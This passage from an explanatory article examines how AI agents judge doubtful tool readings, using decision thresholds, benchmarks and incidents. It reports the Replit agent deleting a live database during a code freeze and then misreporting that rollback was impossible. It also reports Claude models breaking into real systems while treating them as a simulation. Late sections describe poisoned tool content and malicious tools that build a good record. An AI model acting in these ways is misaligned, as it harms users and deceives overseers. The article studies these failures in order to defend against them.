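| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best partly because it kept calling tools from every group. After the change to the new group, it used all three groups in 51 percent of turns and sent only a quarter of its calls to the one that worked. This approach completes the task when broken tools return a failure message. If the faults were silent, the agent would get conflicting answers with no error message to help it choose between them.

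An instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's accuracy score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly changed the other two models' scores. Ye calculates this score by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. A record kept in code would not depend on the model. After 15 successes, with one call a turn and a discount factor of 0.8, four failures would lower the old group's estimated reliability below the 50 percent assigned to an untried group. Without discounting, it would take 16 failures.

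In other experiments, models tended to stick with what had worked before. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that in a card-sorting test with hidden rule changes, all the models except DeepSeek erred mostly by keeping to the old rule, whereas people made more random errors. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards equally often. They almost always tried the one labelled X first, and early wins reinforced that choice. An agent may similarly favour whichever tool it tried first.

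An agent should keep using a tool after a brief fault, but not after a lasting change. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *ScrambleToolBench*. They replaced the names of 28 tools with meaningless codes, and 15 models had to learn what each tool did by trying it while working through five tasks. In one condition, a quarter of the codes moved to different tools between tasks. In another, 15 percent of valid calls timed out at random.

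On average, the models completed all five tasks in 32 percent of episodes when nothing changed, 23 percent when codes moved and 26 percent with timeouts. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in all three conditions. When moving codes, timeouts and a step limit were combined, it completed none, and the average across models was 3 percent.

Toh and colleagues suggest that models in the combined condition could no longer tell brief faults from lasting changes, but their retry data only weakly support this. Compared with timeouts alone, the share of timed-out calls that agents eventually repeated fell for eight models but rose for seven. The step limit also made the combined condition harder, whether or not models could tell the two apart.

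Four of the models also had a version in which they could keep notes on each tool in a permanent file, including how confident they were. All four completed more episodes with moving codes when they had this file. But the notes could also preserve errors. Calls to outdated codes fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but rose from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Giving a model the record doesn't ensure that the model will use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed small models five rounds of answers from two other agents, one always right and one always wrong, then swapped the agents' roles in the next round. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong agent, but accuracy mostly changed little. For one trained model on maths problems, the swap lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 81.1 percent when the agents gave their reasoning.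 Judging the reasoning directly served the models well there, so ignoring the record was not necessarily a mistake. But a bare "0 of 12" from a tool comes with no reasoning to judge, so ignoring the tool's record would be a mistake.

The models used the record better when they assessed it in a separate step before seeing the new question. On a set of programming problems where the agents gave only their answers, this raised one untrained model's accuracy from 50.0 to 75.7 percent.

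Models are also poor at estimating reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their beliefs after receiving a claim from a named source. When the models rated the source's reliability first, the size of the change correlated at 0.46 with their ratings but only 0.089 with the source's measured reliability. This suggests that much of the error was in the ratings, which a record of checked results could replace. Showing the model that record may not be enough, since in Yang and colleagues' tests, labels stating a tool's reliability only partly reduced overreliance on web search. If a tool has a very poor record, the software can remove it from the agent's list and keep testing it with known-answer queries until it works again.

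## Deciding whether to act, check again, wait or report

The on-call agent may be right to act even though the outage has only a 16 percent probability of being real, because the decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Suppose that moving the shop to the backup site unnecessarily costs 50, mostly in orders lost during the move, and that waiting through a real outage costs 200 more than moving would.

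### The threshold for acting

If *p* is the probability of an outage, moving the shop has an expected cost of 50(1 − *p*), because the move is a mistake only when there is no outage. Waiting has an expected cost of 200*p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 50 / (50 + 200) = 20 percent.

In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless action divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a missed event. Above this threshold, acting has the lower expected loss. At 16 percent, the expected loss is about 32 for waiting and about 42 for moving, so the agent should wait if these are its only two choices.

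The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975 as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* derives it from the value of four outcomes: treating a sick patient (*U*₁), treating a healthy one (*U*₂), leaving a sick one untreated (*U*₃) and leaving a healthy one untreated (*U*₄). Treatment is better when

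*pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂ > *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄.

Solving for *p* gives the same threshold, with *U*₄ − *U*₂ as the loss from a needless action and *U*₁ − *U*₃ as the loss from a missed event. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), so only the ratio of the two losses matters. A missed outage is four times as bad as a needless move, so the threshold is one in five.

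Different treatments therefore call for very different levels of certainty. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy.

The weak point of this calculation is the costs, which are hard to estimate. If a missed outage costs 300 instead of 200, the threshold falls to 14 percent and the agent should move the shop. During a midday sale, when a missed outage might cost 1,000, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Doctors have the same difficulty, and the meningitis article reports no consensus on how best to determine the threshold. The probability is also uncertain, and its plausible range of 6 to 61 percent extends above and below the original threshold.

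### What a check is worth

Before choosing between moving and waiting, the agent can check the load balancer, which showed an outage in 95 percent of real outages and 1 percent of other cases. It can then base its choice on the result.

Of the 5,950 reports of "0 of 12" in the earlier calculation, 955 were real outages. The load balancer would miss about 48 of these, at a cost of 200 each. It would also confirm about 50 of the 4,995 false reports, and each would lead to a needless move costing 50. The average cost is

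(48 × 200 + 50 × 50) / 5,950 ≈ 2.

Since waiting has an average loss of 32, the check is worth making if it adds less than about 30. Checking first also makes the rough estimates matter less. As the true probability ranges from 6 to 61 percent, the average loss is between 1 and 6 for checking first, between 20 and 47 for moving at once, and between 12 and 122 for waiting.

Other checks are worth much less:

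| Choice at 16 percent | Expected cost, without the price of the check |
|---|---|
| Move the shop at once | 42 |
| Wait | 32 |
| Check a source that shares 60 percent of the metrics tool's false reports | 27 |
| Query the metrics tool again, if half of its false reports come from brief glitches | 21 |
| Check the independent load balancer | 2 |

A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. On the night of the risky change to the replicas, "0 of 12" meant a 98 percent chance of an outage. If the load balancer then showed no outage, the probability would fall to 71 percent, still far above the threshold, so the agent should move the shop without checking the load balancer. With these error rates and costs, that check can change the decision only if the probability of an outage before the check is between about 0.3 and 83 percent. Chu and Huang's models often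 ran checks that could not change their decisions.

A good check can also take too long to be worth making. Suppose an outage costs 10 a minute and a person would notice it after 20 minutes without the agent's help, which gives the figure of 200. On an ordinary night, a five-minute load balancer check would bring the expected cost to about 10, well below 32. But on the night when the team had changed both the replicas and the metrics tool, the probability of a real outage was 73 percent. Moving at once would then cost about 13, and making a one-minute check first would cost about 14. The check would be worth making that night only if it took less than about 50 seconds.

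### Smaller and reversible steps

A builder can also lower the threshold by reducing the cost of a needless action. If the team automates the return from the backup site, so that a needless move costs 10 instead of 50, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. At 16 percent, the agent should then move the shop unless it can check first. The threshold can be much higher for an action that destroys data. If doing it needlessly would cost 5,000 and it could save at most 200, the agent needs to be at least 96 percent sure.

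The agent could send 5 percent of customers to the backup site instead of moving the whole shop. If the outage is real, their orders will succeed while everyone else's fail, so this step also tests the reading independently. It is reversible only if the team can later copy the backup site's orders into the main database. The team should test that copying before an incident, because an untested undo procedure may not work.

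Limiting how much an agent may change at once reduces the damage when the reading is false. For example, the software could let the agent restart only one replica at a time and require each one to answer a query before the next restart. If all 12 replicas are really down and each restart takes two minutes, this takes 24 minutes. Raising the limit after each success, to two replicas, then four, then the remaining five, takes eight minutes, and the agent still stops after one replica if the first restart does harm.

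Many monitoring rules wait for several bad readings in a row. If readings come every 30 seconds, requiring three adds a minute to the response, and that minute costs 10 in every real outage. The extra minute filters out only brief faults, as does repeating a call to the same tool. Such a rule can also miss a real fault that comes and goes, like Cloudflare's. Requiring three bad readings out of the last five would catch more of these faults.

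### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of an app it was helping Jason Lemkin build. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission, but the agent could still write to the live data because development and production shared a database.

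The agent's database queries had returned an empty result. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent telling Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. The agent inferred that something had cleared the data in between. By its own later account, it then ran "npm run db:push", which changes a database's structure to match the description in the code.

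Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a July 20 statement that NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and promised a postmortem. The account of which command the agent ran and why comes from the agent's own messages, and SaaStr's account includes no command log to confirm it.

The messages also don't show whether the data were already gone when the agent ran its queries. If they were, the empty result was correct and this command did not delete the data. If they were still there, the empty result was false and led the agent to destroy a working database. SaaStr gives the second account but doesn't explain why the queries came back empty.

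Running the command was a mistake in either case. Changing a database's structure can't bring back missing records, so the command could do great harm and almost no good, and the threshold for running it was close to 100 percent. The agent could have counted the rows through a second connection, checked which database it was querying, or asked Lemkin. It later wrote that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, the software behind it, had reported "No changes detected", but that message covered only the database's structure and didn't guarantee that its contents were safe.

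The agent's best-known explanation is that it "panicked". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed. When he pressed it for reasons, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent wrote this after the event, in a conversation that already contained the accusation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command and no evidence that it felt anything.

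The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which carries The Register's report, quotes his July 19 post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, so it may have had nothing to check its claim against. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. The engineer Jack Vanlightly notes that Lemkin recovered the data only by going against the agent's advice.

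Replit's agent can no longer modify the production database directly, according to the company's documentation. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and lets the user test the app on an updated copy of the production database. These limits work whether or not the agent interprets an empty result correctly.

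### How to report a doubtful reading

An agent that neither acts nor dismisses a reading should tell someone about it, in enough detail for them to judge it without repeating the agent's work. For "0 of 12", the report might contain:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| The reading | The metrics tool reports 0 of 12 replicas healthy |
| Its source and age | The collector took the readings at 3:09, and the tool returned them at 3:10 |
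| The competing explanations | All replicas are down, or the collector has stopped and the wrapper is writing zeros |
| What the agent has checked | The load balancer shows a normal error rate at 3:13, and orders were still arriving at 3:09 |
| What the agent has not checked | Whether each replica answers a query directly |
| What it has done and will do | It has changed nothing, and will check the load balancer every minute until 3:30 |

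Opening the report with "All replicas are down" would present the tool's reading as fact, and the reader might act on it without reading the rest. The Replit agent avoided this by writing that the database "appears" empty. But the only explanation it offered was that something had cleared the data, which gave Lemkin no reason to suspect the query.

Listing what the agent has not checked helps the reader choose the next step. It also keeps a long list of completed checks from looking more thorough than it is, especially if several of those checks rely on the same collector.

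The experiments with falsified responses showed that agents seldom volunteer such doubts, so a builder should require these fields in the agent's report. The software can fill in the source and the time of measurement itself.

### Needless alerts and tired responders

Suppose waking a person counts as a loss of 5, and the person needs five minutes to reach the right decision. A real outage adds a loss of 50 over those five minutes, so the expected loss is 5 + 50*p, where p is the probability of a real outage. At 16 percent, that is about 13, which is much better than moving the shop or waiting, but worse than a quick look at the load balancer. If the load balancer shows no outage, the probability falls to 1 percent and the agent should not wake anyone. It can send a report for whoever maintains the metrics tool to read in the morning.

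Frequent needless alerts can make people slower to respond. If the person takes 15 minutes instead of five, the cost of waking them at 16 percent rises from 13 to 29, hardly less than the cost of waiting. The range of probabilities in which it makes sense to wake someone also shrinks:

| Cheapest choice if no further check is possible | Response in 5 minutes | Response in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
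| Wait | Below 3% | Below 10% |
| Wake someone | 3% to 45% | 10% to 22.5% |
| Move the shop | Above 45% | Above 22.5% |

Researchers have studied this effect in alarm systems for decades. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so most alarms are false. People then trust the system less, respond more slowly and respond to fewer alarms, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon. The low threshold follows from the same formula as before. If a missed event does 99 times as much harm as a needless alarm, the system should sound an alarm when the probability of a real event reaches 1 percent. The calculation goes wrong when it leaves out how each needless alarm affects the response to the next one.

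Evidence is mixed on how much false warnings lead people to ignore a warning system. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) cites Breznitz, and Dixon and colleagues, as finding that people tend to ignore systems with too many false warnings and may respond worse to critical events. In driving simulator studies by Bliss and Acton and by Wickens and Dixon, drivers complied less with collision warnings when the system was more prone to false ones. Two other simulator studies found similar compliance at different rates of false warnings. One of these also found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability.

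Most of this research concerns drivers and operators who have seconds to react to a sound or a light. An engineer can weigh the content of a written report, so a good report may do less damage than a false siren even when the reading is wrong. The studies don't test that, though *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. In that study, people looked for mines in sonar images with an automated aid, and only some of them were told how its rate of false detections had changed. The rate had a significant effect on those who had not been told. A team could likewise show the on-call engineer how many of the agent's last 50 alerts were real.

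An agent that rarely raises an alert creates the opposite problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research in which people monitoring highly reliable systems were more likely to become complacent and miss failures. In one experiment, participants detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If an on-call agent goes a year without reporting any doubt, the engineers may stop checking its decisions.

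There is a good case for having a new agent escalate frequently, because nobody yet knows how well it judges its tools, and the engineers can often reach sources that it can't. Each answer also adds a checked result to the tool's record. The case weakens as the record grows, and people may not tolerate many interruptions anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lets users decide when and how often it asks before acting, and that some coders let it make more decisions alone, in part to save time.

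A sensible compromise is to record every doubt but interrupt people only when a prompt answer could change the outcome. Many needless alerts are also easy to prevent. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists tightly coupled equipment, small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety as common causes of nuisance alarms. At the shop, 12 replicas that depend on one collector should produce one alert instead of 12, and an alert about a count that keeps switching between 11 and 12 can wait until morning.

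## When a true reading is dismissed as a fault or a test

An on-call agent that dismisses a true "0 of 12" as a tool fault may have weighed the evidence sensibly and been unlucky. Or it may have rejected the reading because it didn't match the world described in its language model's training data, which end on a certain date.

### Expectations with an end date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. It can fall long before the model's release, and people keep using the model for months afterwards. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. Its training data doesn't cover the 16 months in between, so a correct report of an event from that period can look like an error.

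Suppose the metrics tool dates its response "October 2026" and the agent's model has a cutoff of January 2025. As before, the tool is reliable 95 percent of the time, and an unreliable tool would show such a late date 1 percent of the time. If the model starts with a 1 in 100,000 probability that it is already October 2026, the basic formula raises this to only about 2 percent, and the agent concludes that the tool's clock is wrong. If the model instead starts at 50 percent, to allow for the usual gap between cutoff and use, the result is over 99 percent. Only the starting probability *h* differs between the two cases, so the error comes entirely from *h*.

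In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo (2026) suggests that strong prior beliefs could explain why some models reject the actual date, a correct calculation or dramatic recent news from an accurate tool. Guo cites an earlier study, ClashEval, in which a model could use outside evidence if its initial confidence was low.

### Maduro's capture and the year 2025

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity also denied it, while Claude and Gemini got it right. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus quotes ChatGPT blaming the "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation.

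Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* calls ChatGPT's denial of the raid expected behaviour, because ChatGPT 5.1's training data ended in September 2024. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended a year before the raid, answered correctly because it could search the web.

ChatGPT and Perplexity also had web search. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), researchers at Columbia's Tow Center report that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, once it searched. Its training data had probably not changed in those two days, so they blame the earlier failure on the automatic step that decides whether a question needs a search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

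Republic World (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT cited news articles about the capture but treated them as speculative, which is closer to dismissing a tool response. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the news in the same test. This is one outlet's account of a single exchange.

Gemini 3 made a similar error about the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model on November 17, 2025, the day before its release, and it insisted that the year was 2024. When he offered proof, it accused him of tricking it with fake images and search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once Karpathy turned on its search tool.

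Gemini rejected a fact when a user stated it but accepted it from its own search. ChatGPT apparently had not searched before its first denial either. These cases are therefore better evidence that models fail to call a tool than that they reject its response. They are also consistent with Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, in which models adopted far fewer false results from a user's message than from a tool.

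### How often models ignore a result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured both failures on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a value chosen to contradict what the model was likely to remember. A response counted as "Result-Ignore" if the model called the tool but did not use the result. A rule-based program and two language models voted on each label.

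The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column leaves out tasks in which the model never called the tool.

| Model | Did not call the tool | Ignored the result | Ignored, as a share of tasks with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
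| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 38.3% |

Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result in less than 6 percent of tasks. As with the chatbots and the news, every model except Llama 3.1 8B more often failed to call the tool than ignored its result. Finance had the highest rate of ignored results, perhaps because models have strong associations with figures such as share prices. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity, as measured by the rule-based program alone, which can miss correct paraphrases.

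The tool values in Soni's ToolFailBench were invented, so a model that gave a remembered figure instead may have been right about the real world. ToolFailBench counts this as a failure, but Yang and colleagues' experiment with falsified responses would count it as a success. A model that always copied the tool's value would never ignore a result in ToolFailBench, but it would adopt every falsehood in Yang and colleagues' experiment. ToolFailBench's label also doesn't show why a model left a value out. The model may have left it out without judging the tool to be faulty.

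In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked at tool results that were correct. They studied models trained to solve maths problems by alternating between written reasoning and Python code. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. Its reasoning gave 18 and its code gave the right answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

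A language model checked more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the solving model's reasoning and a tool's result. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in over half of the conflicts the solving model followed its own reasoning. For each of four models on four sets of problems, at least 15 percent of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool result.

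This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that models often adopt a code runner's false results, because the percentages measure different things. Xu, Ji and colleagues report a share of wrong answers, which doesn't show how often the models ignored correct results overall. Their models also worked through a problem at length around each call, so they often had their own answer to favor over the code runner's. Doubting the result is sensible if the model has written the wrong program, because the code runner can only run the code it receives.

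A model's expectations can also override what is in an image. Guo found that models that read images often report an essential part of an object as visible when it has been removed from the picture. An agent that checks equipment through a camera could make the same mistake.

### Taking real systems for a simulation

An agent can also accept that a reading is accurate but decide that it describes a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports cases of this. The company had told three Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

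The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model treated the systems as simulated for most of its run but stopped after concluding that one was real.

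Mythos 5 made the same mistake about the date as Gemini 3. The research model similarly raised the possibility that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet whose clock was set in the future.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in a September reassessment because the claim had rested on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The researchers had shown each tool response from the Mythos 5 incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence that way at only 1 percent of its steps. It described the evidence as part of the simulation at 72 percent and did not address the question at the rest.

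The comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. The original also had a good reason to start with the simulation explanation, which its instructions had given it. Even so, it called real evidence simulated at a large share of steps, which suggests that the earlier context distorted how it read new responses. The gap was smaller for the research model, which called 31 percent of the evidence real while it was considering the question, compared with 66 percent for fresh copies.

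In a further experiment, the researchers added signs at one point in the transcript that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued with its plan about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from taking its original route. This suggests that misreading the evidence was only part of the problem, and that the idea of being in a simulation may have served partly as a justification for carrying on.

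The research model may have stopped by luck. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays.

### Why "this is a test" is a poor explanation to act on

An agent can fit almost any evidence to the idea that it is in a simulation. It can attribute realistic details to the designers' skill and odd ones to their mistakes.

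Some surprising readings do make it more likely that the agent is in a test. In the running example, "0 of 12" appears in about 0.6 percent of real queries. If half of all tests of on-call agents include such a reading, it is about 84 times as common in tests as in real queries. An agent that initially estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a test should raise that estimate to about 8 percent, which leaves a 92 percent chance that the shop's real systems are involved.

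For many decisions, the agent can ignore this probability altogether. Let *q* be the probability of a test and *p* the probability of an outage if the situation is real. If nothing in the shop depends on the agent's choice during a test, the expected costs from the earlier example become

Moving the shop: (1 − *q*) × 50(1 − *p*)

Waiting: (1 − *q*) × 200*p*.

The factor 1 − *q* appears in both, so it cancels, and the threshold for moving the shop remains 20 percent. The agent should act as it would if it were certain that the shop was real, which is also the behavior a well-designed test is meant to measure.

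The calculation changes if an action would gain something in a test but do harm in reality, as in the Anthropic exercises. Suppose an action gains 1 point in a simulation but does 1,000 points of harm if the systems are real. The action is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 during a replay how likely its target was to be real, its answer was 5 percent. After they asked why it was continuing, it lowered this to between 1 and 2 percent. With the invented point values, even a 1 percent chance that the target is real would mean an expected loss of about 10 points for a gain of about 1.

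### Whether over-trust is the larger problem

Most of the experiments in which agents adopted false content did not measure how often the same agents rejected true content. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MemToC*. They asked each model 542 factual questions without a tool, then again with a tool response that was either correct or false. This showed what each model did when it was right and the tool was wrong, and when it was wrong and the tool was right.

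| Model | Kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the correct tool when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% |

These models gave up a correct answer far more often than they failed to use a correct tool. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better on both measures, at 21 and 96 percent. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with correct and falsified searches.

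But a low error rate can still produce many errors if correct responses are much more common than false ones. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B disagrees with a tool 1,000 times, and the tool is right in 950 cases and the model in 50. At the rates above, the model would fail to use about 66 correct responses and give up about 41 correct answers of its own. The first error is more common when the tool is wrong in fewer than about 8 percent of such conflicts, so an agent with a very reliable tool could make most of its mistakes by doubting correct responses.

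The matter is unsettled for other reasons too. In Kraishan's experiment, agents reported a problem after 26.8 percent of successful calls in fault-free runs, though they may not have rejected the data. MemToC tested mostly small, old models, and its correct tool responses were ordinary facts. Models may be much more likely to reject a true report that every replica has failed, or that the year is later than they expect.

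Warning a model that a tool might be unreliable can also make it dismiss correct responses more often. When Varlamov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B such a warning, it kept its own correct answers 13 percentage points more often but used correct tool responses 7 points less often. When they instead let it withhold an answer and report the disagreement, its use of correct tool responses fell from 88 to 24 percent.

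## When someone has falsified the response

The tool faults discussed so far were accidents, but someone may also falsify a response to make an agent do something. For example, a competitor might want the shop to move to its backup site during a sale. An attacker can put false content in a source that the agent reads, such as a web page, or change a response on its way to the agent.

This differs from prompt injection, a better-known attack in which someone hides instructions in the data, such as a command on a web page to send someone a file. A falsified "0 of 12" contains no instructions, so a filter for hidden commands won't catch it. The agent acts on it because doing so would be right if the number were true.

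### What changes when a fault has an author

Unlike a broken program, an attacker can choose content that passes the agent's checks. For example, a false replica count can have the right type, add up to 12 and carry a current timestamp.

An attacker can also imitate the signs of a real event. In the earlier example, a gradual fall in the count raised the probability of an outage to 85 percent because accidental faults rarely produce such a fall. Suppose an attacker falsifies the response to one query in 1,000 and always includes a gradual fall. In a million queries, real outages produce 573 responses with a gradual fall, accidental faults produce 100 and the attacker produces about 1,000. When a response shows a gradual fall, the probability of an outage is now only 34 percent.

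When a second reading from the load balancer also shows an outage, the probability that the outage is real rises to 98 percent if the attacker can't reach the load balancer, but only to 35 percent if the attacker controls both tools.

The rate of one in 1,000 is also much harder to estimate than the rate of accidental faults, because it depends on what the attacker can gain, and old responses may not show that. Attackers can also choose when to send a false report. One is especially likely to work during the midday sale, when the agent should move the shop at a probability of only 5 percent.

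### Poisoned content and misleading structure

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of deceiving an agent through its tools. One puts false claims in what the agent reads. The other changes how the information is linked, so that the agent wastes effort even if it believes nothing false. The main tests covered five models from 2024 in about 11,000 runs.

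The researchers asked models to judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages. With no false passages, the models gave wrong verdicts 7.9 percent of the time. One false passage raised this to 40.2 percent, three to 55.8 percent and five to 57.9 percent. False passages could therefore mislead the models without being a majority, although the other passages may not all have addressed the claim.

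Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the models most often, in 54.8 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for formal passages with citations and 36.9 percent for vague, informal ones.

Cautious wording also made models reject more true claims, 14.5 percent compared with 6.8 percent for confident wording. An attacker might therefore discredit a true report just by making it sound uncertain. But judging by the percentages, the difference is probably only about ten errors compared with five, and two of the five models account for the whole increase.

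To test misleading structure, the researchers added invented papers that cited one another in a loop to a network of real scientific papers, then had the agents follow references through it. Four of the five models entered a loop in 25 to 96 percent of runs and then spent 44 to 73 percent of their retrieval steps on invented papers. The fifth, Llama 3 70B, entered one in only 5.6 percent of runs, mostly because it rarely followed references. An on-call agent could lose time in the same way if it followed false incident notes from page to page during an outage.

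The researchers repeated both tests on five newer models, with about 100 scenarios each:

| Model | Wrong verdicts, five false passages in ten | Runs that entered a loop | Steps wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

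Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack does not predict resistance to the other, and add in their abstract that it often increases vulnerability to the other. Their main evidence is a statistical model trained to predict when one attack would succeed. It predicted the other attack's success barely better than chance (0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). This suggests that the attacks exploit different weaknesses, but not that resisting one makes an AI model more vulnerable to the other.

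The results for individual models point slightly the other way. In the table, the two models that best resisted false content also entered the fewest loops. Among the older models, excluding Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. These are too few models to establish a pattern, but even the most resistant new ones entered loops in more than half of their runs, so a builder should test for both weaknesses.

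### A tool that behaves well until it matters

A tool's record is good evidence about accidental faults, but an attacker can build a good record on purpose. After 1,000 correct results, a tool gets a score of 99.9 percent under the formula for reputation scores. If a malicious tool would have returned the same 1,000 correct results as an honest one, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them. Known-answer queries have the same weakness if the attacker can recognise them.

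*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-Bench, a benchmark of 1,970 constructed episodes for this situation. In each episode, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call, and a defence has to decide whether to allow it. In the malicious episodes, the tool behaves plausibly at first but would do harm on the final call. Each malicious episode has a closely matched safe one. Because the benchmark tests the decision to allow a call, it doesn't measure whether agents believe false readings.

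| Defence | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, using Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword rule | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| ToolShield | 100% | 0% |

VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own method, counts warnings and inconsistencies in the early calls, combines them with details of the proposed call, and has a model trained on similar episodes score the risk. In a version based on Llama 3.1 8B, the defence rejected 89.0 percent of safe calls when given only the proposed call, but 18.8 percent when also given the history.

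However, the history helps only if the malicious tool leaves traces in it. In the paper's worked example, two of the three early calls reported that the data did not match its checksum, a short code used to detect changes. A tool that behaved normally until the final call would leave VISTA-Guard much less evidence. The method also rejected 25.5 percent of safe calls when Yan and colleagues tried it on unfamiliar tools.

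### Noticing a falsehood without acting on it

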